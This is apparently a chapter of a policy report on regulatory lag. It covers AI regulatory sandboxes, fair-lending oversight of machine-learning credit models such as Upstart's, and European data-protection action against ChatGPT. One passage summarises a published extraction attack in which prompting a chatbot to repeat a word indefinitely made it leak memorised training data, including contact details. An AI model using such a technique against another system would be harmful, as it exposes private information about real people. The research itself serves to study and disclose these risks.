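The FCA's sandbox covers one industry, which the regulator already knows. An AI Act sandbox might have to assess both credit models and medical devices. Its staff would need to understand software, product safety and fundamental rights, and work with the authorities responsible for data protection, equality and consumer law. Ahern doubts that every country will have enough people with these skills.

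Buscemi and colleagues in Luxembourg divided the process of running a sandbox into 29 activities, from advising applicants to monitoring them after they leave. They distinguish a basic sandbox, which gives legal guidance, from an extended one, which also tests a system for accuracy, bias and security. A regulator could run a basic sandbox by itself but would need technical experts for an extended one.

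Suppose a lender claims that its model treats men and women equally. In a basic sandbox, officials could explain which law applies and read the lender's own test results. In an extended one, experts could check the claim by running the model on test data. That would tell the regulator much more. But there is no agreed set of tests, so two countries might reach different conclusions about the same model. Buscemi and colleagues propose open-source software that would let countries build their test environments from the same parts.

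Different interpretations would also let companies choose the country with the easiest sandbox. Ahern wants the European Commission to prevent this with detailed common rules. She also points out that companies may avoid sandboxes because they do not want to reveal trade secrets or faults. An authority that finds a serious risk can suspend a test and must then inform the Commission's AI Office.

### Britain's AI sandboxes

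The FCA set up an AI Lab in 2024 to help financial firms develop and test AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data, software and powerful computers. It received 132 applications and accepted 23 firms, 20 of which presented their work in January 2026 after about five months, according to NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026). It is closer to a laboratory than to the original sandbox, because firms work on their systems in a secure computing environment before offering them to customers.

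AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use their systems in the market. The FCA received 52 applications for the first round, which closed in September 2025, and the banks NatWest and Monzo were among those it chose (FCA, 2025). It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so the number of applications shows only that firms are interested.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own sandbox in 2019 and chose ten of 64 applicants for the first round. The sandbox helps organisations work out how to use personal data lawfully in new products. The law still applies to participants, but the regulator told them that an accidental breach during the work would not immediately lead to enforcement action.

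One of the first participants, Onfido, checked people's identities by comparing a selfie with an official document, and used the sandbox to study whether its software was less accurate for some ethnic groups. Another, FutureFlow, wanted to find signs of money laundering by analysing payments across several banks without using customers' names.

The Information Commissioner's Office publishes reports on projects that have left its sandbox, so other companies can read how it applied the law. This partly answers the complaint that sandboxes help only the few firms that get in. But the reports mostly describe the projects and the advice given, and do not measure whether people's data was safer afterwards.

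## Credit decisions made by machine learning

In 2017 the CFPB gave a no-action letter to Upstart, an American company whose software uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The letter and its successor covered Upstart's ordinary lending for almost five years, far longer than a test in the British sandbox. Neither Congress nor the CFPB has written rules specifically for such software. Lenders that use it must follow the credit statutes of the 1970s, which ban discrimination and require reasons for a refusal. Regulators relied mostly on letters and guidance to explain how those laws applied, and the CFPB withdrew much of this material in 2025.

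### From scorecards to learned models

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for a few features, such as the length of her credit history, and the lender approves her if the total is high enough. Statisticians set the points by studying past loans, but anyone with the scorecard can recalculate the total.

A learned model also starts from past loans, but software finds the patterns and can combine features in ways no one specified. For example, the model might count a short time in a job against most applicants but not against recent graduates. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) said its model used more than 800 variables and had learned from more than 9 million repayment events. The variables included education and employment history as well as the usual credit records.

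A credit model can still use information about race and sex after both are removed from its data, because other variables are correlated with them. Some American colleges have mostly Black students, so the name of a college carries information about race. Customers' purchases can reveal their sex, and their type of phone may hint at their age or income. Lawyers call a variable a close proxy if it helps a model's predictions solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic such as race. Deliberately using a close proxy is much like using the protected characteristic itself.

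Many variables are harder to classify because they predict both race and repayment. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart's prices with hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), it reported that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. The test covered only a few hypothetical applicants, but it led to years of outside scrutiny of the company.

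### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

A lender's adverse action notice must give the main reasons for a refusal, or say that the applicant can ask for them. A lender that uses a simple scorecard can find those reasons by arithmetic. Suppose it starts all applicants at 600 points, adds 4 for each year of credit history, subtracts 2 for each percentage point of their card limit that they use, and subtracts 30 for each payment missed in the past two years. Applicants need 550 points to pass.

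An applicant has four years of credit history and one missed payment, and owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. She scores 600 + 16 − 120 − 30 = 466, so the lender refuses her. To choose the reasons for the refusal, the lender can compare her with the average applicant who only just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, suggests this method.

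| Feature | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Points lost by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 4 | 10 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Share of card limit used | 60% | 35% | 25 × 2 = 50 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are the applicant's heavy use of her card limit and her short credit history. The lender still has some choice, because the commentary also lets it compare her with the average of all applicants, which could change the order of the reasons.

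Correlated features cause more trouble. People who use most of their card limit also tend to owe a lot, and a learned model may treat either fact as the same warning sign. Suppose such a model replaces the 2-point deduction with a single 50-point deduction for anyone who uses more than half their limit or owes more than $5,000. The applicant meets both conditions, so she still falls 89 points short of the average person who just passed.

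One way to explain an applicant's score is to change each feature separately and see how many points she regains. Another is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory, by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the effect of each.

| Feature | Points regained by changing it alone | Points lost by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | 0 | 25 |
| Amount owed on cards | 0 | 25 |
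| Years of credit history | 24 | 24 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 15 |

The first method lists the applicant's credit history and missed payment as the two main reasons. The second lists her card use and card debt. The two lists have nothing in common, although both calculations are correct and use the same model and applicant. A model with hundreds of variables may have many that overlap in this way, and Regulation B does not specify which method a lender must use.

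### Guidance and its withdrawal

The CFPB addressed part of this problem in two circulars, a form of guidance. In the first, issued in May 2022, it told lenders that they could not use a model so complicated that they could not give specific reasons for its decisions. In the second, issued in September 2023, it told them that they could not tick the nearest box on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form if the true reason was something else. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

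Neither circular settled which calculation to use when features overlap.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in a single notice. In the notice, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

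Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports borrowers' lawyers, explains that those lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits (NCLC, 2025). A court may find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, as it could before. But a lender that gives vague reasons now has less cause to fear the CFPB, and few applicants sue over a vague explanation.

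### The letter to Upstart

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014. Upstart (2017) explained in its request for the first letter that Cross River Bank made the loans, relying on Upstart's model to decide whether to lend and on what terms, and that investors could then put money into the loans.

Upstart wanted reassurance about discrimination law. Regulators expected lenders to test their models statistically, but had not said what results would be unacceptable for a model that used machine learning and unusual data. Upstart therefore could not be sure that any amount of testing was enough.

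In a September 2017 no-action letter, the CFPB's staff said they had "no present intent" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The assurance covered only the model Upstart had described, and borrowers could still sue. The agency also said it was not endorsing the model's variables or methods. Venable's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017) notes that such letters were informal and non-binding, and did not cover the separate ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

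In return, Upstart had to test its model and report the results regularly. The CFPB published some of the results in August 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. People with credit scores between 620 and 660 were about twice as likely to get a loan.

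These figures are encouraging, but Upstart produced them and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the hypothetical traditional model used for comparison, with ordinary credit data and no machine learning, so a real competitor's model might have done better. Upstart's own model differed from the traditional one in both data and method, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from asking about education.

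The CFPB issued a second no-action letter in November 2020, which required Upstart to report significant changes to the model before making them. In April 2022 Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to review them, but Upstart wanted to respond quickly to market changes and asked to end the letter instead, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Order Terminating Upstart No-Action Letter* (2022). The agency ended it that June. In its order, the agency also mentioned a risk that the public would misunderstand the letter.

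This episode is a good example of the pacing problem. Upstart had released nine major versions of its model in six years, and an agency that must examine each version can easily delay the next. Upstart was also no longer a small experiment, since its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the CFPB.

The no-action letter gave the CFPB figures it might not otherwise have seen, but other lenders still did not know how much testing was enough. The CFPB adopted a new policy on no-action letters in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later along with other guidance, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025).

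### What the monitor found

In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor was Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, working with statisticians and data scientists. Before the monitor began its tests, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students were on average equal to the rest.

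The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex or age. But its method could not test the combinations of variables that a machine learning model creates internally, so some of those combinations could still be proxies.

The monitor also compared approval rates. If a lender approves 38% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.76. The monitor considered a gap large enough to investigate if the ratio was below 0.90, as it was for Black applicants. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found smaller gaps for Hispanic and female applicants that did not cross this threshold. The firm had to estimate applicants' race, which adds some uncertainty to all these ratios.

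This does not contradict the 2019 figures. Suppose the old model would have approved 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, and the new model approves 38% and 50%. Approvals rise by about a quarter in both groups, but the gap between them remains. The CFPB's figures mostly compared Upstart's model with an older one, while the monitor assessed whether the model's results were equal enough.

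As the monitor understood the law, a lender could defend a gap in approval rates by showing that its model served a legitimate business need, unless another model would meet that need with a smaller gap. The monitor therefore trained many alternative models and examined two closely.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
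| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's model predicted repayment perfectly, which it did not. The monitor thought Model 2 would probably have been a workable replacement, since it predicted defaults about as well and its overall accuracy was within the original model's margin of uncertainty. The monitor did not recommend Model 4. Upstart had already updated its model by the time the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended a method for judging future versions.

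Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but not that one. It argued that its business depended on accuracy, and that the right test was to measure the difference in accuracy between two models directly. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) leaves the dispute unresolved. Upstart's test is better at detecting whether one model is more accurate. But a detectable difference can be too small to matter, and the existing model is usually more accurate because its developers tuned it for accuracy alone. Lenders will seldom adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model's accuracy exactly.

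### The Apple Card inquiry

In August 2019 Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card. That November David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. Customer service staff could not explain the difference to Heinemeier Hansson, and many people blamed a sexist algorithm.

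The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervised Goldman's bank, examined thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the bank could explain its decision in every case where someone had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

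The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. It said lenders had to give reasons only when they refused credit, so a woman who received a card with a low limit had no right to an explanation. The bank had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, but it dropped this rule within days of the complaints.

The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar credit records, but weaker evidence about whether those records put women at a disadvantage. The New York regulator compared applicants with similar credit characteristics, whereas Upstart's monitor deliberately did not adjust for them, because even a legitimate feature can widen a gap between groups that another model would narrow. For example, a wife whose name is not on the mortgage may be as likely to repay as her husband, and if the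 model underrated her, the regulator's comparison would not reveal it.

### Unequal effects after 2026

Lawyers call an unjustified difference in results "disparate impact", and Regulation B called the test for it the "effects test". From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress intended such a test to apply to credit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, and it received about 64,500 comments, according to HousingWire. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

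Under the CFPB's new rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. In the CFPB's view, a lender that uses a neutral criterion now violates the Act only if it uses the criterion as a proxy, intending to discriminate (Orrick, 2026). Lenders may still check their models for proxies and unequal results, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

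The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex and does not mention effects. The CFPB argues that the Act is therefore best read as not allowing disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral policies for their unequal effects, and that a regulation based on what legislators said elsewhere could not override the Act's words. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* replies that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted disparate-impact liability for 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims, though in 2015 it accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

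The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second lawsuit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The change matters especially for learned models, because they can produce a large gap that nobody intended. Under the old test, a lender that found a gap had a legal reason to look for a fairer model. The federal credit rule no longer provides that reason, although the lender may still worry about state law, its reputation or a future administration.

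The CFPB issued its final rule repealing the effects test only about five months after proposing it, so a rule is not always much more durable than guidance. But opponents can challenge the repeal in court using the CFPB's published reasons and its answers to comments.

### States fill some of the gap

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, who said the company had failed to test its models for unfair results. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023 the lender also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and report to her office.

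New Jersey went further in December 2025 by adopting rules on disparate impact under its civil rights law, which covers lending. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites both states as examples of continued enforcement. A lender that uses one model nationwide may have to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere, but borrowers in other states would get that protection only as a side effect.

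### Europe starts from data protection

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a specific law allows it, or a contract with the person makes it necessary. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to review the decision.

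EU restrictions on automated decisions left a gap in Germany, where the credit bureau SCHUFA calculated scores but said that banks made the decisions, while the banks often could not explain the scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bureau therefore cannot avoid the restrictions just by leaving the final decision to a bank. National courts still decide how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

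In a second case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but showing how different data would have changed the result might. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

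For the applicant scored with the simple scorecard above, such an explanation might be that she would have passed if she had used only 18% of her card limit. That is more useful than "heavy use of credit", because she learns how much lower her use needs to be. But under the GDPR she would have to ask for this explanation, and many people never will.

The EU has added rules aimed more directly at lenders. Under a revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, people can ask for an explanation and human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. Lenders may not use data from social networks for these assessments. The AI Act requires companies that build credit-scoring systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. Many lenders will also have to assess the effects on people's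 rights before using these systems. The Act's duties for credit scoring were delayed and apply from December 2027. EU law also bans practices in the supply of services that disadvantage people by race or sex without justification, so Europe has kept the kind of protection that the CFPB removed.

### How long learned credit models waited

| Date | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | About 2012, with the German lender Kreditech | 2014, Upstart's platform |
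| Mass use | No reliable count | 2021, with 1.3 million loans through Upstart |
| First formal act by a regulator | May 2020, European Banking Authority guidelines on automated credit models | February 2017, the CFPB's inquiry into alternative data and new credit models |
| Binding rules in force | November 2026 for consumer credit, December 2027 for the AI Act's duties | None written for the product |

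In the United States, the regulatory lag had reached about five years by December 2026, although the credit laws of the 1970s had applied to Upstart since its first loan. Borrowers had more federal protection against a biased model in 2017, when the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, than they did after July 2026.

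## Chatbots trained on personal data and the European response

The GDPR, which gave Europeans rights over automated credit scores, was already in force when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Chatbots in Europe have therefore always had to follow rules on personal data, although nobody wrote those rules with chatbots in mind. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to stop ChatGPT in Italy four months after its launch. OpenAI changed the service within weeks, but no court has ruled on whether it trained its first models lawfully.

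### Where personal data enters a chatbot

Most of the personal data comes from training text. A chatbot runs on a language model, software that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on ChatGPT, OpenAI took more than 99% of the text for the first stage of training from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Web pages contain information about many people who have never used a chatbot. OpenAI said that it left out sites with large amounts of personal data, but that it could not exclude all personal information because the model needed it to learn how language works.

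Users add more personal data in their conversations, for example by describing an illness or pasting in a colleague's email. OpenAI can train later models on these chats unless the user opts out. It told the Garante that it removes names and other identifiers before training.

Many chatbots also have a memory, a set of notes about the user that the software saves and includes in later conversations. Users can connect some chatbots to their email, calendar or, since 2026, bank account. A company can delete a saved note or disconnect an account fairly easily, but removing something a model has learned in training is much harder.

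### Why a trained model is hard to correct

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and each passage of training text changes a great many of them slightly. The same parameters also help to predict unrelated text, so engineers can't simply find the ones that contain a person's address and erase them, the way a credit bureau can delete a mistaken line from someone's file.

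The chatbot may still output the address. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it produced other text, some of it copied exactly from the training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data this way for about $200.

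Models also generate false statements about real people. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's regulator about a ChatGPT answer that gave his home town correctly but described him as the murderer of two of his children.

OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects such errors with additional training where it can, and otherwise filters the chatbot's answers so that the information does not appear. If someone asks for erasure, OpenAI filters the answers and leaves the information out of future training. A filter hides the information from most users but does not change the existing model. The only sure way to remove the information is to train a new model without it, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Researchers are developing cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is difficult to prove that these remove the information completely.

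### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in the country. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

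The Garante gave four grounds for its order. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no apparent legal basis for using the data in training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13.

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. One is the person's consent, and another is that the use is necessary for a contract with the person. A third, "legitimate interest", does not require consent. To rely on it, the company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for that purpose, and the person's interests must not outweigh the company's. People can object to the use of their data on this basis.

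On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI made certain changes. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine, seven of them due by the end of the month.

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published an explanation and put a link to its privacy policy on the sign-up page |
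| Base training on consent or legitimate interest, not on a contract | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | Created an online form for Europeans and an opt-out for users' chats |
| Correct false information about people, or erase it if correction is impossible | Took requests by form or email while it looked for better methods |
| Keep out young children | Asked users for their age, and later hired a company to verify ages in Italy |
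| Agree on a public information campaign with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices without agreeing on them first |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI had offered some of the changes across Europe and beyond. But the Garante had not required OpenAI to ask for consent or retrain its models, so the chatbot that returned had probably learned from the same text.

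### The fine and the court

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide revenue in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for lacking a documented legal basis, clear information and age checks before the 2023 order. Another €5.68 million was for the information campaign, which the Garante thought unlikely to reach most of the people whose data OpenAI had used. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to report the March bug to the Garante, although OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority in time.

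OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected a major consumer service, and that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. The Garante replied that OpenAI had chosen to offer a free service to the whole world, and that a company must comply before it uses people's data. OpenAI's argument would exempt every new online service from data protection law until it became popular.

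The Garante fined OpenAI because the company could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training. The regulator did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on web pages.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdiction alone, without examining the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals chiefly with the authority of that country. OpenAI had set up its European base in Ireland on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante had sent the question of accuracy to Ireland because it considered that breach to be continuing, but the court rejected its claim that it could still punish breaches that had ended before OpenAI's Irish base was set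 up.

If other courts follow this ruling, a company could end one authority's case by opening an office in another member state. The new authority could use the evidence already collected, but would have to be willing to pursue the case. As of early December 2026, Ireland's authority does not appear to have published a decision on ChatGPT's accuracy.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is slightly too harsh, because in 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

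### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer whose model is anonymous does not have to act on requests to correct or erase information in it. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that personal data is "dematerialised" once software has converted the text into numbers for training. Hamburg's authority similarly argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. That September, Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, for a common position.

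The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely both that somebody could extract the person's data from the model and that the data could appear in answers to questions, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the methods that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

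A model that anyone can download needs stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can use, because more people can attack it. A model built to imitate one person's voice from recordings can never be anonymous. Most chatbots fall in between, and the Board left authorities to judge each one separately. It set no numerical limit for the risk and did not assess any particular chatbot.

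The Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest, but only after weighing it against the interests of the people whose data they use. The weighing takes into account what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted about her divorce on a small forum in 2009 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. A developer can improve its case by skipping sensitive websites or those that prohibit automated collection, or by letting people opt out before training starts.

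The opinion also considers what should happen if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer uses it | Authorities decide case by case. If they order the developer to delete the data, it cannot go on using that data in the model |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company should have checked whether the developer obtained the data lawfully |
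| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, but authorities can still act against the original training |

In serious cases, an authority can order a developer to erase the training data or even the whole model, if that is proportionate. But under the rule in the last row, a developer can profit from unlawful training if it can prove that the finished model is anonymous. Anonymity protects the people in the data from further exposure, but this rule does less than ordering erasure to discourage other developers from taking data unlawfully.

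### Deleting a model in the United States

The FTC dealt with this problem more directly in its case against Everalbum, a Californian company with a photo storage app, Ever. The company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on. According to the FTC, it switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside the EU and three American states, and users could not turn it off. The three states had laws on biometric data, so the company seems to have been more careful where specific rules existed.

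Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019. Between 2017 and 2019 it combined users' photos with millions of public ones to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses, according to the lawyers Millar and Marshall.

In May 2021, the FTC finalized a settlement requiring Everalbum to delete the photos, the face data derived from them without consent, and the models it had built with them (FTC, 2021). Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In earlier cases, the FTC had let companies keep such algorithms, according to the World Privacy Forum.

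Everalbum paid no fine, but losing the models may have hurt it more than a modest fine would have. A company that can keep a valuable model may treat a fine as a cost of building it. The order did not close the business, however, as Everalbum had already shut down the app and continued to sell face recognition under the name Paravision, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*.

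The same remedy would be much harder to use against a large chatbot. Everalbum had trained a few single-purpose models on a well-defined set of photos from its users. Deleting a general-purpose model because some of the web pages it was trained on contained personal data would disrupt millions of users, and a European authority would have to show that the deletion was proportionate. The FTC's case also depended on Everalbum's broken promises. The FTC would have found it harder to accuse a company of deception if the company had made no promises about its training data, whereas the GDPR applies whatever a company has promised.

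### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set duties according to a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a machine. This approach made little sense for language models, which can do tasks as different as writing poems and summarising medical records, and the draft had no separate rules for them.

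Member states had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but the chatbot made the discussion urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of these models, and negotiators agreed on a final version that December. Developers must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

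The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the timetable as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to make EU digital law simpler and cheaper to follow. The part on AI became law in July 2026 and gave the makers of high-risk systems more time, partly because the technical standards they needed were late. The dates below come from the original Act and the changes listed by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

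| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers, and a duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Two more bans, and a duty to mark AI-generated content from systems already on sale before August 2026 |
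| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, originally due in August 2027 |

The AI Act does little for people whose data was used to train a chatbot. The summary of training content describes the main sources but not the individuals who appear in them. The Act also gives those people no new right to correct or erase their data, so they still depend on the GDPR. One change in the omnibus makes personal data easier to use by giving companies a wider legal basis for processing it to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

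### Proposed changes to data protection law

The other part of the omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, was not yet law in early December 2026. On 21 October, member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes a new article confirming that companies can develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on this basis, but that its use has been legally disputed. The new article would largely end that dispute in developers' favour.

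In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and says it would create huge loopholes. Supporters could answer that asking every person mentioned on the web for consent is impossible, and that legitimate interest already requires companies to weigh people's interests. But few people know whether their data is in a training set, so few would object even if they had the right to.

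According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, whereas the Commission had proposed narrowing it. A narrower definition might have helped developers argue that a model's parameters contain no personal data.

The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then has to negotiate with the member states. Its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

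### A quick response or an uneven one?

| Date | Chatbots in the European Union |
|---|---|
| Launch | 30 November 2022, ChatGPT |
| Mass use | By March 2023, with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy alone |
| First formal act by a regulator | 30 March 2023, the Garante's order |
| Binding rules in force | August 2025 for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, but the GDPR had applied since May 2018 |

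Of the products examined so far, only M-Pesa drew a formal response from a regulator sooner after its launch than ChatGPT did. The GDPR covers any use of personal data, whatever the technology, so the Garante did not need a new law or a new definition of its powers. It also had staff and emergency powers ready, unlike Kenya's data protection office, which opened a year after the law it was supposed to enforce. Users and non-users gained a way to object to training, which OpenAI had not previously offered to non-users.

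But the response depended heavily on one authority. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, and national authorities had no common position on AI models until the Board issued its opinion in December 2024. Ireland's authority, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, mostly negotiated with them. In June 2024, at the Irish authority's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead with a revised version in May 2025.

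General law worked best on the parts of a chatbot that resemble an ordinary online service, such as privacy notices, age checks and users' chats, which OpenAI could change in weeks without changing the model. It worked less well on personal data already in the model, where full compliance might have meant building a new one. The Garante did not require this. By the time the Board explained when authorities could require it, hundreds of millions of people were using models trained in the same way. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, even though the law applied from the start.

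The regulatory lag was almost two and a half years, measured from March 2023 to the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models. But those duties barely cover personal data. If the member states' position is adopted, the first GDPR article written specifically for AI will make it easier to train models on people's data.

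## AI assistants connected to bank accounts

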